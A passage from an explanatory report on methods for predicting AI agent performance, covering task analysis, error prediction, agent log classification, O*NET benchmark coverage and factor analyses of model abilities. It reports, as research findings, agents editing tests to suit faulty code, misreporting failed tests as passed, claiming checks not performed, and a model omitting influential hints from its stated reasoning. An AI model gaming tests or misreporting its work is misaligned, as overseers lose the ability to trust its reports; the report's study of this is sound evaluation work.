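The researchers modelled one scripted call for each of 15 types of call. They built the models for the new workstation from the manufacturer's specifications, without watching anyone use it. The models predicted that an average call would take 0.63 seconds longer than on the old one. NYNEX meanwhile ran a four-month trial with real customers, and calls on the new workstation took 0.65 seconds longer once operators were used to it. The company had been about to buy equipment that would have cost almost $2 million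 a year in extra working time.

The models also explained the result. Most of the keystrokes the designers had removed took place while the customer was talking, so removing them saved no time. One keystroke had moved to the end of the call, where everyone had to wait for it. The new workstation also took about half a second longer to show the first line of text, which operators needed before they could greet the caller. *The Precis of Project Ernestine* (Gray, John and Atwood, 1992) recalls that people blamed the trial for the surprising result until the models showed why the workstation was slower.

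The predictions for individual types of call were much less accurate. Eight of the 15 were off by more than 20%, with errors ranging from −63% to +49%. The overall forecast was close partly because these errors cancelled out. Much of the inaccuracy came from using a single script for each type. For example, one scripted customer gave far more information than the operator needed, which made the scripted call almost twice as long as the real ones.

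GOMS works for experts who do routine work and make few mistakes. Gray and colleagues chose telephone operators partly because operators recognise each kind of call and seldom have to solve a problem. Most of the invoice task is problem solving, and its outcome depends on mistakes that GOMS does not model. The method might give evaluators cheap estimates of human time for routine tasks, but the long tasks for which METR has few measured times are rarely routine.

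### Error prediction and human reliability analysis

Other methods predict mistakes. In SHERPA (Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach), the analyst starts from a hierarchical task analysis and checks each of its smallest operations against a list of possible errors. For operation 3.3 of the invoice task, they would ask what happens if the performer forgets it, does it too early or does it to the wrong records. In a related method, TAFEI (Task Analysis for Error Identification), the analyst compares the person's actions with the states a device can be in and looks for ways to reach an undesirable state.

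Stanton and Baber, in *Error by design*, had people use both methods to predict users' errors on a vending machine. Both did better than unaided judgement, and neither was clearly better than the other. *Validating TAFEI* reports acceptable agreement when people repeated an analysis, though the method's developers ran that test. Stanton compared four methods and found that pooling predictions from several analysts and methods worked better than three of the methods alone, but no better than the best one. Baber and Young (2021), in *Making ergonomics accountable*, say much work still remains before the field can vouch for the reliability and validity of its methods.

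Human reliability analysis goes a step further and attaches probabilities to errors, mainly for nuclear plants and other hazardous industries. One well-known technique is HEART, which Jeremy Williams developed in Britain in the 1980s. The analyst picks a basic error probability for the type of task and then adjusts it for each condition that makes errors more likely:

error probability = basic probability × Π [(multiplier − 1) × share + 1]

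Π means the analyst multiplies the terms for all the conditions together. The multiplier is the largest effect a condition can have, and the share, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that effect the analyst thinks applies.

HEART includes a condition that ability scales and act counts leave out, which is having no obvious way to reverse an unintended action. Its multiplier is 8. Correcting records from a finished list resembles a HEART task type with a basic error probability of 0.003. If nobody checks the result independently, a full multiplier of 3 applies. With a share of one half for irreversibility, the probability of an error is

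0.003 × 3 × [(8 − 1) × 0.5 + 1] = 0.0405

or about 4%. With a command that restores the old records, it would be about 1%. However, the analyst chose the share of one half. Moving it from 0 to 1 changes the answer from 0.9% to 7.2%, so an eightfold difference depends on judgement alone.

Barry Kirwan (1997) ran the best-known test of human error probability estimates. Thirty British practitioners estimated the error probabilities of 30 tasks whose true rates Kirwan knew, with ten practitioners using each of three techniques, including HEART. The estimates of 23 practitioners correlated significantly with the true rates, and 72% of all estimates were within a factor of ten. No technique clearly outperformed the others.

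An estimate that is accurate to within a factor of ten is useful in a nuclear plant, where an engineer needs to tell an error that happens once in 100 attempts from one that happens once in 100,000. Agents fail far more often. If an agent gets the records wrong 5% of the time, any estimate between 0.5% and 50% would be that accurate, and an evaluator could not use it to decide whether to trust the agent. HEART's basic probabilities and multipliers also describe people, so they may not apply to agents, but its list of conditions may still be worth borrowing.

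### Training people and predicting performance

The strongest evidence for cognitive task analysis comes from training. Tofel-Grehl and Feldon (2013) combined studies that compared training based on cognitive task analysis with training based on other sources of content. On average, the groups whose training used cognitive task analysis scored 0.87 standard deviations higher (Hedges's g), which is a large effect. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person in those groups did better than about 81% of the comparison group. The analysis included relatively few studies, and the effect varied a lot with the method and the setting.

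This shows that the interviews and analyses uncover things learners need to know, but not that an analyst can use them to forecast who will succeed or which tasks will be hardest. An accurate list of cues for the invoice task would help a new engineer avoid mistakes, but it doesn't give the probability that an engineer without the list will make one. Of the methods here, only GOMS has forecast performance closely in a large trial, and it forecast time on routine work.

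The training result suggests that evaluators could put an expert's cues into an agent's instructions. If telling the agent to look for paid invoices raised its success rate on the invoice task from 40% to 70%, the evaluator would know that missing knowledge had caused many of the failures.

### Checking a benchmark task before a run

An evaluator can also use a task analysis to find out which decisions a benchmark task tests. For each decision, they ask whether an agent could get it wrong and still pass.

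Several of the cues in the invoice analysis fail this check. The hidden tests compare the stored totals with the correct ones. If none of the customers in the test data has paid a wrong amount, an agent can pass without checking payments. If a second table stores the totals and the tests don't cover it, an agent can pass while leaving the two tables in conflict. Because the tests examine only the final state, they can't distinguish an agent that rehearsed the correction from one that ran an untested script on the real records and was lucky. A pass would be stronger evidence that the agent had responded to these cues if the evaluator added a paid invoice to the data, extended the tests to the second table and checked the log for a rehearsal.

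The analysis should describe what the performer must achieve, since the expert's own steps may not be the only good ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, studied three AI tools on SWE-bench Verified. One of them, Agentless, takes a model through fixed stages and so isn't an agent in the usual sense. It solved 13 problems that humans had repaired by changing several files, and it changed only one file in 12 of them. Some of these single-file repairs may be simpler and just as good, while others may have left faults that the tests didn't cover. A goal such as "every part of the program rounds in the same way" would help an evaluator tell the difference, but a step such as "edit these three files" would not.

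### Dividing and classifying agents' logs

After a run, an evaluator can read the agent's log instead of relying on anyone's memory, but logs can be very long. *AgentPProf* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes three failed attempts to set up a password-protected code server. The logs contained 489 operations and 4.6 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and would have taken a person hours to read.

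Their program divides such logs much as a hierarchical task analysis divides a task. A language model looks for points where the agent switches from one subtask to another, names each stretch with a short phrase such as "diagnose authentication", and keeps dividing each stretch until it reads as one coherent piece of work. Because the same names recur across runs, the evaluator can add up the operations and tokens used for each subtask. In the three failed attempts, diagnosing authentication accounted for 21% of the operations but 46% of the tokens. The agents had kept trying variations of the same connection method without fixing the faulty login details. Sorting by type of command would have hidden this, since 102 of the 105 authentication operations were labelled "run".

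Zheng and colleagues tested the divisions against stages that people had marked in 405 logs. They used a measure called B³ F1, which compares the group the program put each operation in with the group people put it in, and gives a perfect match a score of 1. The program scored 0.764, a statistical method 0.663, and grouping by type of command 0.541. The program's score is good, but less impressive than it looks, because even a method as crude as grouping by type of command scores above 0.5.

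A log divided into stages contains only what the agent did, unlike a task analysis, which lists the task's goals. If an agent repairs the invoice code but forgets the records, the log will not show that a stage is missing. An evaluator who has the list of goals can spot the omission at once.

Liu and colleagues classified failures by hand. Two of them read 50 logs and drafted a list of failure types. Four people then applied the list to 150 problems that at least one of the tools had failed to solve, with two people reading each case independently. The final list has 25 types in three phases: finding the fault, repairing it, and testing and revising the repair. Several types would be serious in the invoice task. For example, some agents read the output of a failed test and concluded that the test had passed. Others changed the test to suit their faulty code, or lost track of the original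 goal after an unrelated error.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is 0.75 if two raters agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 20% by chance. Liu and colleagues report values from 0.72 to 0.77 for the type of failure and the step at which the decisive mistake happened, which is substantial agreement on a difficult judgement. But two of the four raters had written the list, and all four could propose changes to it during the work, so outsiders might agree less.

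The classification took about 620 person-hours, or roughly four hours per problem, on top of 100 hours for the first draft. An expert needs about four hours to do the invoice task itself. Few evaluators could spend that long classifying every task, and the results go out of date. All three tools used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024.

Language models can do the sorting at much lower cost. *RepoLaunch* (2026) drew up a list of failure types from 100 failed runs, then used GPT-5.2 to classify all the failed runs on a newer set of repair tasks. In fewer than 4% of them, the agent got stuck in a loop of failed edits, compared with 23.4% in an earlier study of GPT-4. The two studies used different tasks and lists of failure types, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but Kwa and colleagues saw a similar change between GPT-4 and o1. Finding the right place in the code was still a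 major problem.

Patterns in failed runs can also mislead, because hard tasks produce both failures and odd behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that OpenHands, one of their two agents, finished 80% of its successful runs within 25 rounds but took 54 rounds to finish 80% of its failed runs. The agent may have wasted effort in the longer runs, or the failed tasks may have needed more work. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) assembles data that can help separate these explanations, with 9,374 logs from 19 agents that attempted the same 500 tasks. Researchers can compare successful and failed runs on the same task, which keeps difficulty constant. The agents still differ in ability, so behaviour that is more common in successful runs may be typical of stronger models rather than a cause of success.

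A better test is to change the agent and see whether its performance improves. Liu and colleagues added a second agent to review the first one's work and correct its course. The pair solved 24 of 108 problems that OpenHands had failed to solve. Some of that improvement could be luck, because an agent that failed once may succeed on a second attempt without help.

### Actions and stated reasons

Many agents also write down their reasoning as they work. This resembles the account an expert gives in an interview, but it is weaker evidence than the commands. A log can establish that an agent changed 400 records without a rehearsal, whereas an agent may write "I have checked that no customer has paid" without having checked.

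Stated reasons can seem sincere and still leave out what influenced a decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to follow a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. This problem could affect parts of Liu and colleagues' classification, because their raters saw the agents' written thoughts alongside the actions. The raters could be certain that an agent edited a test, but attributing the edit to a flaw in its reasoning was an interpretation.

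People's accounts of their own work have the same weakness. Annett recalls a case in which skilled operators couldn't say which cues they used for an important decision. The analysts blocked one source of information at a time and found that the operators relied on the sound of the machinery, although they had seemed to rely on the sight of the product.

This kind of experiment is much easier with agents. An evaluator can save the state of the invoice task just before the agent chooses which records to correct, then run it 20 times with the payment data and 20 times without. If some customers have paid the wrong amount and the agent chooses the same records either way, it probably isn't using the payment data, even if it wrote that it had checked.

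## How much of human work the agent benchmarks cover

Ability scales, complexity counts and task analysis describe tasks that an evaluator already has. They can't show which tasks a benchmark is missing, because none of them includes a list of the tasks people do, which statisticians call a sampling frame. The closest equivalent for human work is O*NET, the US database that also rates occupations on Fleishman's abilities. Researchers have used it to compare agent benchmarks with the labour market and found the benchmarks heavily concentrated in software. Occupational labels help find such gaps but are poor predictors of whether an agent will succeed.

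### O*NET as a list of tasks

O*NET lists 1,016 occupations and has almost 19,000 task statements for 923 of them, or about 20 per occupation. *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* has 28, such as "Match order forms with invoices, and record the necessary information".

Each statement belongs to one occupation. O*NET also has work activities, at three levels of detail, for comparing occupations. *Browse by Work Activities* defines the 41 most general ones and sorts them into nine groups and four categories: information input, interacting with others, mental processes, and work output. A clerk who checks figures for mathematical accuracy performs the detailed activity "Verify accuracy of financial or transactional data", which falls under the general activity "Processing Information" in the mental processes category. O*NET defines work activities as "general types of job behaviors",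 so they are behaviour descriptions, the first of the four kinds that Wheaton and Hackman distinguished.

Government statistics use the same occupations, so an evaluator can also look up how many people do a job and what it pays. About 1.6 million people worked as bookkeeping clerks in 2024, and their median pay in 2025 was $50,670. Wood's model gives the invoice task 18 information cues but doesn't measure how much of that kind of work exists. O*NET measures this only partly, because it rates a task's importance and frequency but doesn't record how many hours it takes.

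The invoice task does not fit a single O*NET occupation. Repairing the code is part of a software developer's job, which is in the Computer and Mathematical job family. Correcting the records is closer to the work of *Billing and Posting Clerks*, an occupation in the Office and Administrative Support family whose tasks include "Verify accuracy of billing data and revise any errors".

### Mapping 43 benchmarks

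In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) collected 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks. They included benchmarks in which the AI system acts in an interactive environment and at least some tasks resemble real work. They used GPT-5 to label each task with every O*NET job family and work activity that applied, giving it the task's instructions and O*NET's categories.

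Many benchmarks contain thousands of similar tasks, so the team didn't map them all. They added tasks in batches of five until new batches added few new categories, which left 10,288 tasks. WebShop, a benchmark for online shopping, went from 12,251 tasks to 300. The percentages therefore describe the variety of benchmarks researchers have built. They give no extra weight to widely used benchmarks such as SWE-bench, so they don't show how often developers use each one.

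According to the paper's main text, two annotators then checked GPT-5's mappings for 90 tasks and agreed with about 90% of them. The appendix describes three graduate students who checked 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed 92% to 93% of the time. The students graded GPT-5's answers instead of choosing categories themselves, which probably raised agreement. The remaining errors matter most for rare categories, where a few dozen misplaced tasks could double a category's total.

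Together, the benchmarks covered 13 of the 23 job families (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 work activities (85.4%). A single matching task is enough to count a family as covered, which is a very low bar. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, covered 11 families with 220 tasks, while SWE-bench covered three with 2,294.

### Crowded and nearly empty work

Computer and Mathematical work dominates the benchmarks, although by Wang and colleagues' calculation it accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Three other families involve a lot of computer work but have few benchmark tasks:

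| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and Engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

About 58 of the 19,179 examples counted involve legal work. That total exceeds the number of tasks sampled, presumably because one task can be counted in several families.

Wang and colleagues also compared the benchmarks with total pay, calculated by multiplying each occupation's employment by its median salary. For bookkeeping clerks, the figures above give about $82 billion a year. Management stands out as an occupation family with high total pay but few benchmark tasks. Low-paid work such as personal care is also scarce in the benchmarks, so pay alone doesn't explain what they cover. The team thinks convenience explains the pattern better, because benchmark builders prefer work that is easy to specify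 in writing and to check.

The digital shares may overstate how much of this work an agent could do. A language model had to label each of an occupation's tasks as either digital or physical. Persuading a colleague to change a plan isn't physical, so the model may well have labelled it digital. Much of the 88% digital share for managers could therefore be conversation.

The benchmarks concentrate on two work activities, "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers". Wang and colleagues stress that these make up less than 5% of employment, though their separate figures, 3.1% and 2.4%, add up to 5.5%. Both totals make the activities sound more marginal than they are, because the team divided employment among all 41 activities by their importance to each job, which gives an average activity only 2.4%. Getting information is more important than average, and nearly every job involves it.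 The more serious finding is that the benchmarks include very little from the category of interacting with others.

Some of the gaps are specific to agent benchmarks. Wang and colleagues excluded single-step tests, such as questions with a fixed answer, and note that many neglected fields already have plenty of them. They also found only two suitable benchmarks for physical work, because most robotics tests concern basic movements like grasping.

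### Eighteen activities for knowledge work

O*NET's own categories can be awkward for labelling benchmark tasks. Hansen, Norton and colleagues (2014), in *O*NET Work Activities Project Technical Report*, describe a revision of the detailed activities that was meant to help with career exploration and personnel work. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, consider the detailed and intermediate activities too fine for consistent labels, and propose 18 activities of their own:

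| Activity | What the worker does | O*NET statements |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | turns evidence into a supported finding | 1,732 |
| Administration | plans or maintains an organisation's resources and processes | 1,517 |
| Design | specifies a system, plan or service | 992 |
| Inspection | checks something against rules or standards | 963 |
| Troubleshooting | diagnoses a problem and applies or recommends a remedy | 902 |
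| Record-keeping | creates, updates or retrieves official records | 882 |
| Teaching | helps someone learn | 814 |
| Procedure execution | carries out a prescribed procedure | 735 |
| Representation | speaks or acts for a client or organisation | 615 |
| Coordination | aligns people, timing and dependencies | 603 |
| Creative production | makes an original work to a brief | 543 |
| Fabrication | plans or supervises the making of a physical thing | 505 |
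| Appraisal | grades or values something | 453 |
| Advising | fits a recommendation to a person or case | 403 |
| Investigation | reconstructs an event or pattern from evidence | 377 |
| Emergency response | stabilises an urgent incident | 212 |
| Self-study | keeps their own skills up to date | 186 |
| Rule enforcement | upholds rules of behaviour or procedure | 30 |

To get this list, the team kept the occupations that need at least medium preparation, then removed statements that were mainly about manual labour, performance or routine clerical work, which left 12,464 statements. A program grouped 8,372 of these by meaning into 108 clusters, which the team merged into 18 activities with help from a language model. The number 18 depends heavily on the team's judgement, since they rejected earlier rounds of merging that had produced 38, 39 and 16 activities.

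The labels are easy to understand. Two reviewers who saw only example tasks recognised 15 and 16 of the 18 activities, and both matched all 18 once they had the definitions. Matching is easier than labelling a single task, however, because each correct match leaves fewer options. When a second coder labelled three real benchmark tasks, two of the three activity labels only partly agreed with the first coder's. Three tasks are far too few to estimate inter-rater reliability. *The O*NET Work-Activity Taxonomy for Knowledge Work Agents*, a companion page, reports that 98% of 5,826 items from a European list of skills also fit one of the labels. This shows that the labels are broad, but not that different people would choose the same ones.

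The invoice task would be labeled troubleshooting and record-keeping. Hua and colleagues want evaluators to report, along with the label, the test conditions, the product that the work must leave behind, and the part of that product that the score covers. For record-keeping, they say the product should preserve a history of changes to each field. The hidden tests in the invoice task compare totals but don't check whether the agent left a list of the records it changed, which an accountant might need later. The complaint didn't include a request for such a list, so by their rules the score is still valid for the task as set, but it can't support a claim that the agent does bookkeeping properly.

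They found worse problems in APEX-SWE, a software benchmark that includes tasks where agents connect business systems. One such task asks for a script that uploads a file of users. The researchers wrote three bad scripts: one uploaded invented users, one uploaded only the first row, and one scrambled the email addresses. All three passed all six tests, and one added check caught them all. In 13 of the 25 public tasks of this type, the test code would let an agent pass with some of the data wrong. Most of the 13 required a collection of records, as the invoice task does. A benchmark can therefore appear to cover record-keeping while hardly testing whether the records are right.

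### The AI's role and its human teammates

Other schemes classify what an AI system contributes to a person's work. *AI Use Taxonomy* (Theofanos, Choong and Jensen, 2024), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists 16 activities: content creation, content synthesis, decision making, detection, digital assistance, discovery, image analysis, information retrieval, monitoring, performance improvement, personalisation, prediction, process automation, recommendation, robotic automation and vehicular automation.

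The invoice task involves at least detection (finding the wrong invoices), content creation (writing the repair) and process automation (correcting 400 records with a script). The category "performance improvement" is so broad that it could apply to almost any task. NIST's staff drew the list from common industrial uses and compared it with catalogues of government AI projects, but left its validation to future research. The taxonomy has no employment figures or task counts, so it can't serve as a sampling frame. It is more useful for deciding how to evaluate a system, since one that monitors wildfires needs a different measure from one that recommends products.

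Most of these descriptions leave out the people who work alongside agents. Michigan Engineering's *A common language to describe and assess human-agent teams* presents a taxonomy by Hyesun Chung, Xi Jessie Yang and colleagues. Its ten attributes include the numbers of humans and agents, how much they depend on each other, who leads, how they communicate and how long the team lasts. The researchers applied the taxonomy to 103 testbeds, the simulated settings used to study such teams. Fifty-eight had one human and one agent, and only eight had several of each. Only two allowed either a human or an agent to lead.

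Most of the ten attributes would be blank for the invoice task, because nobody works with the agent during the run. If an accountant had to approve the list of records before the agent changed them, the taxonomy's description of the task would include the new teammate, the shared work and the direction of communication. O*NET's labels would barely change, even though the approval might prevent the most expensive mistake.

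### Task characteristics and the use of AI

Benchmark tasks could also be compared with the tasks people give to AI. Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana (2025), in *What Work is AI Actually Doing?*, used data from Anthropic that matched four million conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each task from 1 to 10 on 35 characteristics, such as how often it repeats, how much originality it needs and how serious an error would be. Then they looked for characteristics that went with heavier use.

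Five percent of the tasks accounted for 59% of the conversations, but no task characteristic explained much of this concentration. The strongest correlation with use was 0.173, for generating ideas, which explains about 3% of the variation in the tasks' ranking by use. Predictable tasks came up slightly less often, and social demands made almost no difference.

The correlations might be low for two good reasons. Every task in the data had some use, so the study couldn't compare used tasks with unused ones. It also didn't adjust for how many people do each task, and a common task will lead to more conversations than a rare one even if both suit AI equally well.

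Even a strong correlation would have explained only what people ask AI to do. If someone tried five times to get a usable answer and then gave up, all five conversations would count as use. The invoice task would probably fall into the study's group of "procedural and analytical" tasks, which have moderate routine and little creativity. An evaluator couldn't tell from how often people use Claude for such work whether Claude does it well.

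### Weighting results and predicting success

Labels let an evaluator reweight a benchmark's results to match real work. If an agent solves 80% of a benchmark's 90 software tasks and 40% of its 10 office tasks, a company whose work is 20% software tasks and 80% office tasks should expect the agent to succeed about 48% of the time.

That forecast is uncertain because it depends mostly on ten tasks. Four successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 15% to 70%, which would put the company's expected average between 28% and 72%. A job family with no tasks has no success rate to weight. A map like Wang and colleagues' is therefore useful first for deciding which tasks to build next.

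The right weights depend on the question. Employment suits a study of how many workers agents might affect, and total pay suits a study of economic value. A developer who wants to know how well an agent serves its current users should weight by use, which would favour a small number of tasks.

Labels help much less in predicting success on a single task. Fixing a misspelled field name that left the address off one invoice, then filling in the address, is also troubleshooting and record-keeping, in the same two job families as the original invoice task, but it takes an expert ten minutes. If an agent has a time horizon of four hours at 50% success and one-fifth as long at 80%, METR's curve gives it a 94% chance of success on the address task and a 50% chance on the original invoice task.

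Wang and colleagues' results show the same problem within a single field. They divided agents' logs into steps and used the number of steps as a measure of complexity, following the first part of Wood's model. In software engineering, where agents do best, success fell sharply as the number of steps rose. The team defines an agent's autonomy as the highest number of steps at which it still succeeds often enough:

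autonomy = max {k : success rate on tasks with k steps ≥ H}

Here H is the success rate that the user requires. The definition can mislead if an agent's success rate doesn't fall steadily as tasks get longer. With H at 80%, an agent that succeeds on 90% of three-step tasks, 60% of four-step tasks and 85% of five-step tasks has an autonomy of five, even though it doesn't meet H on four-step tasks.

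A task's job family may still help predict whether an agent succeeds. Wang and colleagues found that agents' results differed between fields, but the benchmarks in each field had often tested different agents, so lower scores in a field could reflect harder work or weaker agents. Testing whether job family predicts success beyond what task length predicts would require running the same agents on tasks from several families that take people equally long.

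### Jobs as people do them now

A common objection to O*NET is that it describes jobs as people do them today, or did some time ago. The bookkeeping record supports this, since its tasks still include operating typewriters and comparing computer printouts with handwritten journals. An archived copy of O*NET's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, & Auditing Clerks* from September 2012 has three task statements that match today's word for word, and O*NET's fuller record from the same month was marked "Updated 2004".

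O*NET does get updates. *What's New?* reports that the August 2026 release has new data from workers and experts for 208 of the 912 occupations with data of this kind. At that rate, updating them all would take more than four releases. The same release added or revised "emerging tasks" for 49 occupations. An earlier one, according to O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*, added tasks involving drones to 55 occupations, which a new source had identified with the help of AI and human experts. Old wording also matters less than it seems, because clerks still check figures, whether on paper or on a screen.

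A deeper problem, which more frequent updates wouldn't fix, is that O*NET records how people divide work among themselves. A company may have a developer repair the invoice code and a clerk correct the records because few people can do both. An agent could do both in one run, and the hardest part would be connecting the two, which isn't on either occupation's task list. Agents could also do work that is too tedious for anyone to pay a person to do, such as recalculating every invoice every night. Some of the abilities evaluators most want to test, such as an agent's ability to modify its own code, aren't part of any human occupation, so O*NET has no tasks to sample for them.

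## Whether human task demands carry over to AI agents

Fleishman's ability scales and O*NET's job families describe work as people do it. An evaluator who rates an agent's task on such ability scales, and expects the ratings to predict success, is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. A task demands certain amounts of certain abilities, whoever performs it.
2. People can judge these amounts.
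3. An agent has a fairly stable level of each of these abilities.
4. An agent succeeds if its levels meet the demands and fails if they fall short.
5. Therefore, people's judgments of a new task's demands, together with an agent's known levels, predict whether the agent will succeed.

In an example from Zhou and colleagues, an AI system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The evaluator should predict failure because the system is two levels short on the second ability. This reasoning is valid, but each of its premises is only roughly true of agents.

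### Different routes to the same result

A person and an agent may solve a task so differently that it makes different demands on them. Prunty and colleagues point out that human programmers rely heavily on planning and on memory for procedures, while AI systems often succeed by matching statistical patterns. In *Abilities and skills*, a chapter written for the OECD, the psychologist Phillip Ackerman notes that people need long and varied practice to diagnose illness well from X-rays and other scans, whereas an AI system needs a large enough database in which to find patterns.

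In the invoice task, an engineer has to remember which causes she has ruled out. An agent may have its whole log available, and then it only has to find the right line among thousands, which demands search rather than memory. An agent that searches well but has a poor memory would then do better than the ratings predict. Zhou and colleagues consider working memory and processing speed not very informative about AI systems, although both are standard in tests of human intelligence.

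Some demands stay the same however a task is done. Any person or agent correcting faulty records, for example, must somehow work out which ones are faulty. A rater can therefore describe such a demand as a function ("keep track of the causes already excluded") rather than a human faculty ("memorisation"). This is the behaviour requirements approach, which Hackman accepted, but it has the old drawback that there is no obvious way to quantify how much of a function a task requires.

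ADeLe's demand levels predicted language models' answers to exam questions, which is evidence that ratings written with people in mind can also work for machines. It doesn't prove that the models met those demands the way people do. A question that requires a person to remember a lot may also require a model to search a lot, so a memory rating could predict failure for the wrong reason, and would then stop working for an agent with a better search tool. Prunty and colleagues accept that their framework can't settle this on its own, and that somebody has to compare the ratings with how deployed systems perform.

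In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) want to know whether AI has the abilities of a well-educated adult. They adapt the tests psychologists give to people and try to avoid tasks that a system could solve through "compensatory strategies". That suits their question, but an evaluator who wants to forecast success would count such solutions, because an agent that compensates for a poor memory and corrects every invoice has completed the task.

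### What raters take for granted

Inventories of human abilities mostly list what distinguishes one adult from another, so they can omit abilities that every adult has and an AI system may lack. Ackerman knows of no suitable taxonomy of the knowledge and skills that nearly all adults share. He mentions sorting mail, which people learn quickly because most can already read letters and numbers in any handwriting. Hand-addressed envelopes were very difficult for early machine-learning systems.

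More recently, Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten broad, equally weighted abilities, using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities. GPT-5 scored 57% overall, up from 27% for GPT-4, but both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, an ability that employers can take for granted in a human bookkeeper.

Asking workers about their jobs doesn't fill the gap, because the employees Prunty and colleagues surveyed seldom chose automatic abilities such as spatial reasoning, object permanence or metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). A rubric helps because the rater has to consider each ability in turn, but whoever writes the rubric must first think of the ability. In the invoice task, for example, the performer must keep track of which database is the copy and which is real, and an engineer describing the job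 might never mention this. An agent that confuses the two will run an untested script on real records, and the evaluator will probably add a scale for this ability only after seeing that happen.

### How many abilities language models have

If AI systems have distinct levels of abilities such as reasoning and memory, their test results would probably show it. Researchers have looked for such abilities with factor analysis, treating each model as a test-taker, and have found very different numbers of them.

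In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, which is hard to explain if there is only one ability. However, the sample was small, and in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Kearns notes that the three factors fit the data less well than social scientists usually accept.

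Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found a single general factor that accounted for 66% of the variation in scores across 591 models. In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also reports one factor, which accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes one large component and a second of borderline significance. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, analysed 60 models on 44 benchmarks and found eight factors.

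The number of factors depends partly on the rule for deciding which ones are real. Kaiser's rule, which Maimon and colleagues used, keeps any factor that accounts for more variation than a single test does. A stricter method, parallel analysis, keeps only factors stronger than those in random data of the same size. The number also depends on which models are included. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among models released after reasoning models arrived. He links the change to models that use tools for some of their reasoning. However, the later group had only four models, and random scores for four models would often give a share nearly as high.

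Even a strong general factor may not be a single ability. If three generations of models score 20, 50 and 80 in mathematics and 30, 50 and 70 in vision, the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, even when separate teams did unrelated work to improve each. Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" world, and contrasts it with a "deep" world in which a single underlying ability improves everything. The second component in its analysis slightly supports the contingent view. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on that component, as they are relatively good at agentic tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which matches the company's known priorities.

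*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) tested how much of the general factor reflects progress over time. The main analysis used 96 model configurations (each a model with a particular reasoning setting) that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, and release date accounted for about half of its variation. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation. Adjusting every score for release date lowered that share to 59.6%, but the sample was too small to rule out no change.

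Zhu then tried to predict each of four benchmarks of professional or agentic work from the other 11. A simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation. Three factors accounted for 81%, a small improvement, even though the standard rule would have discarded two of them. The average did better than the factors with prediction methods that use decision trees, but those methods fitted the data less well.

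One overall ability score gives evaluators a strong baseline that an ability profile has to improve on. These studies can't establish that the profile's dimensions are the human ones. They also provide little evidence about whether one agent's level stays the same across sets of tasks, because they analyse differences among models.

### The case for choosing dimensions in advance

The ADeLe team, a group of Microsoft and university researchers, argues that evaluators should stop trying to discover AI's abilities by factor analysis. The method needs a stable population and a diverse set of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling suitable tests for people, whose abilities have much the same structure from one generation to the next. But AI developers release new kinds of model every few months, and researchers analyse whatever benchmarks are available. Factor analysis also misses abilities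 that nearly all current models lack. For example, it would not detect long-term memory storage if every model in the study scored zero on it.

The team therefore defines its dimensions first, so an ability can have a scale even if all current models have the same level of it. It has found that the initial choice of taxonomy matters little, as long as researchers test its predictions and keep the dimensions that prove useful.

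Language models could have "jagged" abilities, with surprising strengths and weaknesses, even if factor analysis found only one to three abilities. The team considers these claims inconsistent, but this argument is weaker than its others. Jaggedness is a comparison with people, while factors describe how models differ from each other. If every model were excellent at recalling facts and poor at keeping track of objects, and newer ones were better at both, factor analysis would find one factor and the models would still be jagged. The six systems that Prunty and colleagues profiled did have similar patterns of strengths and weaknesses.

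Choosing dimensions in advance solves the problem of a changing population, but it doesn't show that the dimensions are distinct. Prunty and colleagues also started with a fixed list, but had to merge 16 capabilities into eight because the demands rose and fell together. The case for a predefined list depends on its predictions, and ADeLe's predictions are about models answering questions without tools.

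### What a scaffold can supply

An agent's level on an ability also depends on its scaffold. Prunty and colleagues, who profiled models without scaffolds, give the example of a monitor that tracks background events. This effectively supplies object permanence, one of the models' weakest capabilities. Similarly, a tool that lists the available actions reduces the model's need to work out what it can do. A file of notes could partly make up for GPT-5's lack of long-term memory.

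Ackerman raises the same difficulty about tools in general. A dentist who had to find cavities without X-rays would need different skills, and Ackerman doubts that anyone can easily decide which tools to allow when comparing people with AI.

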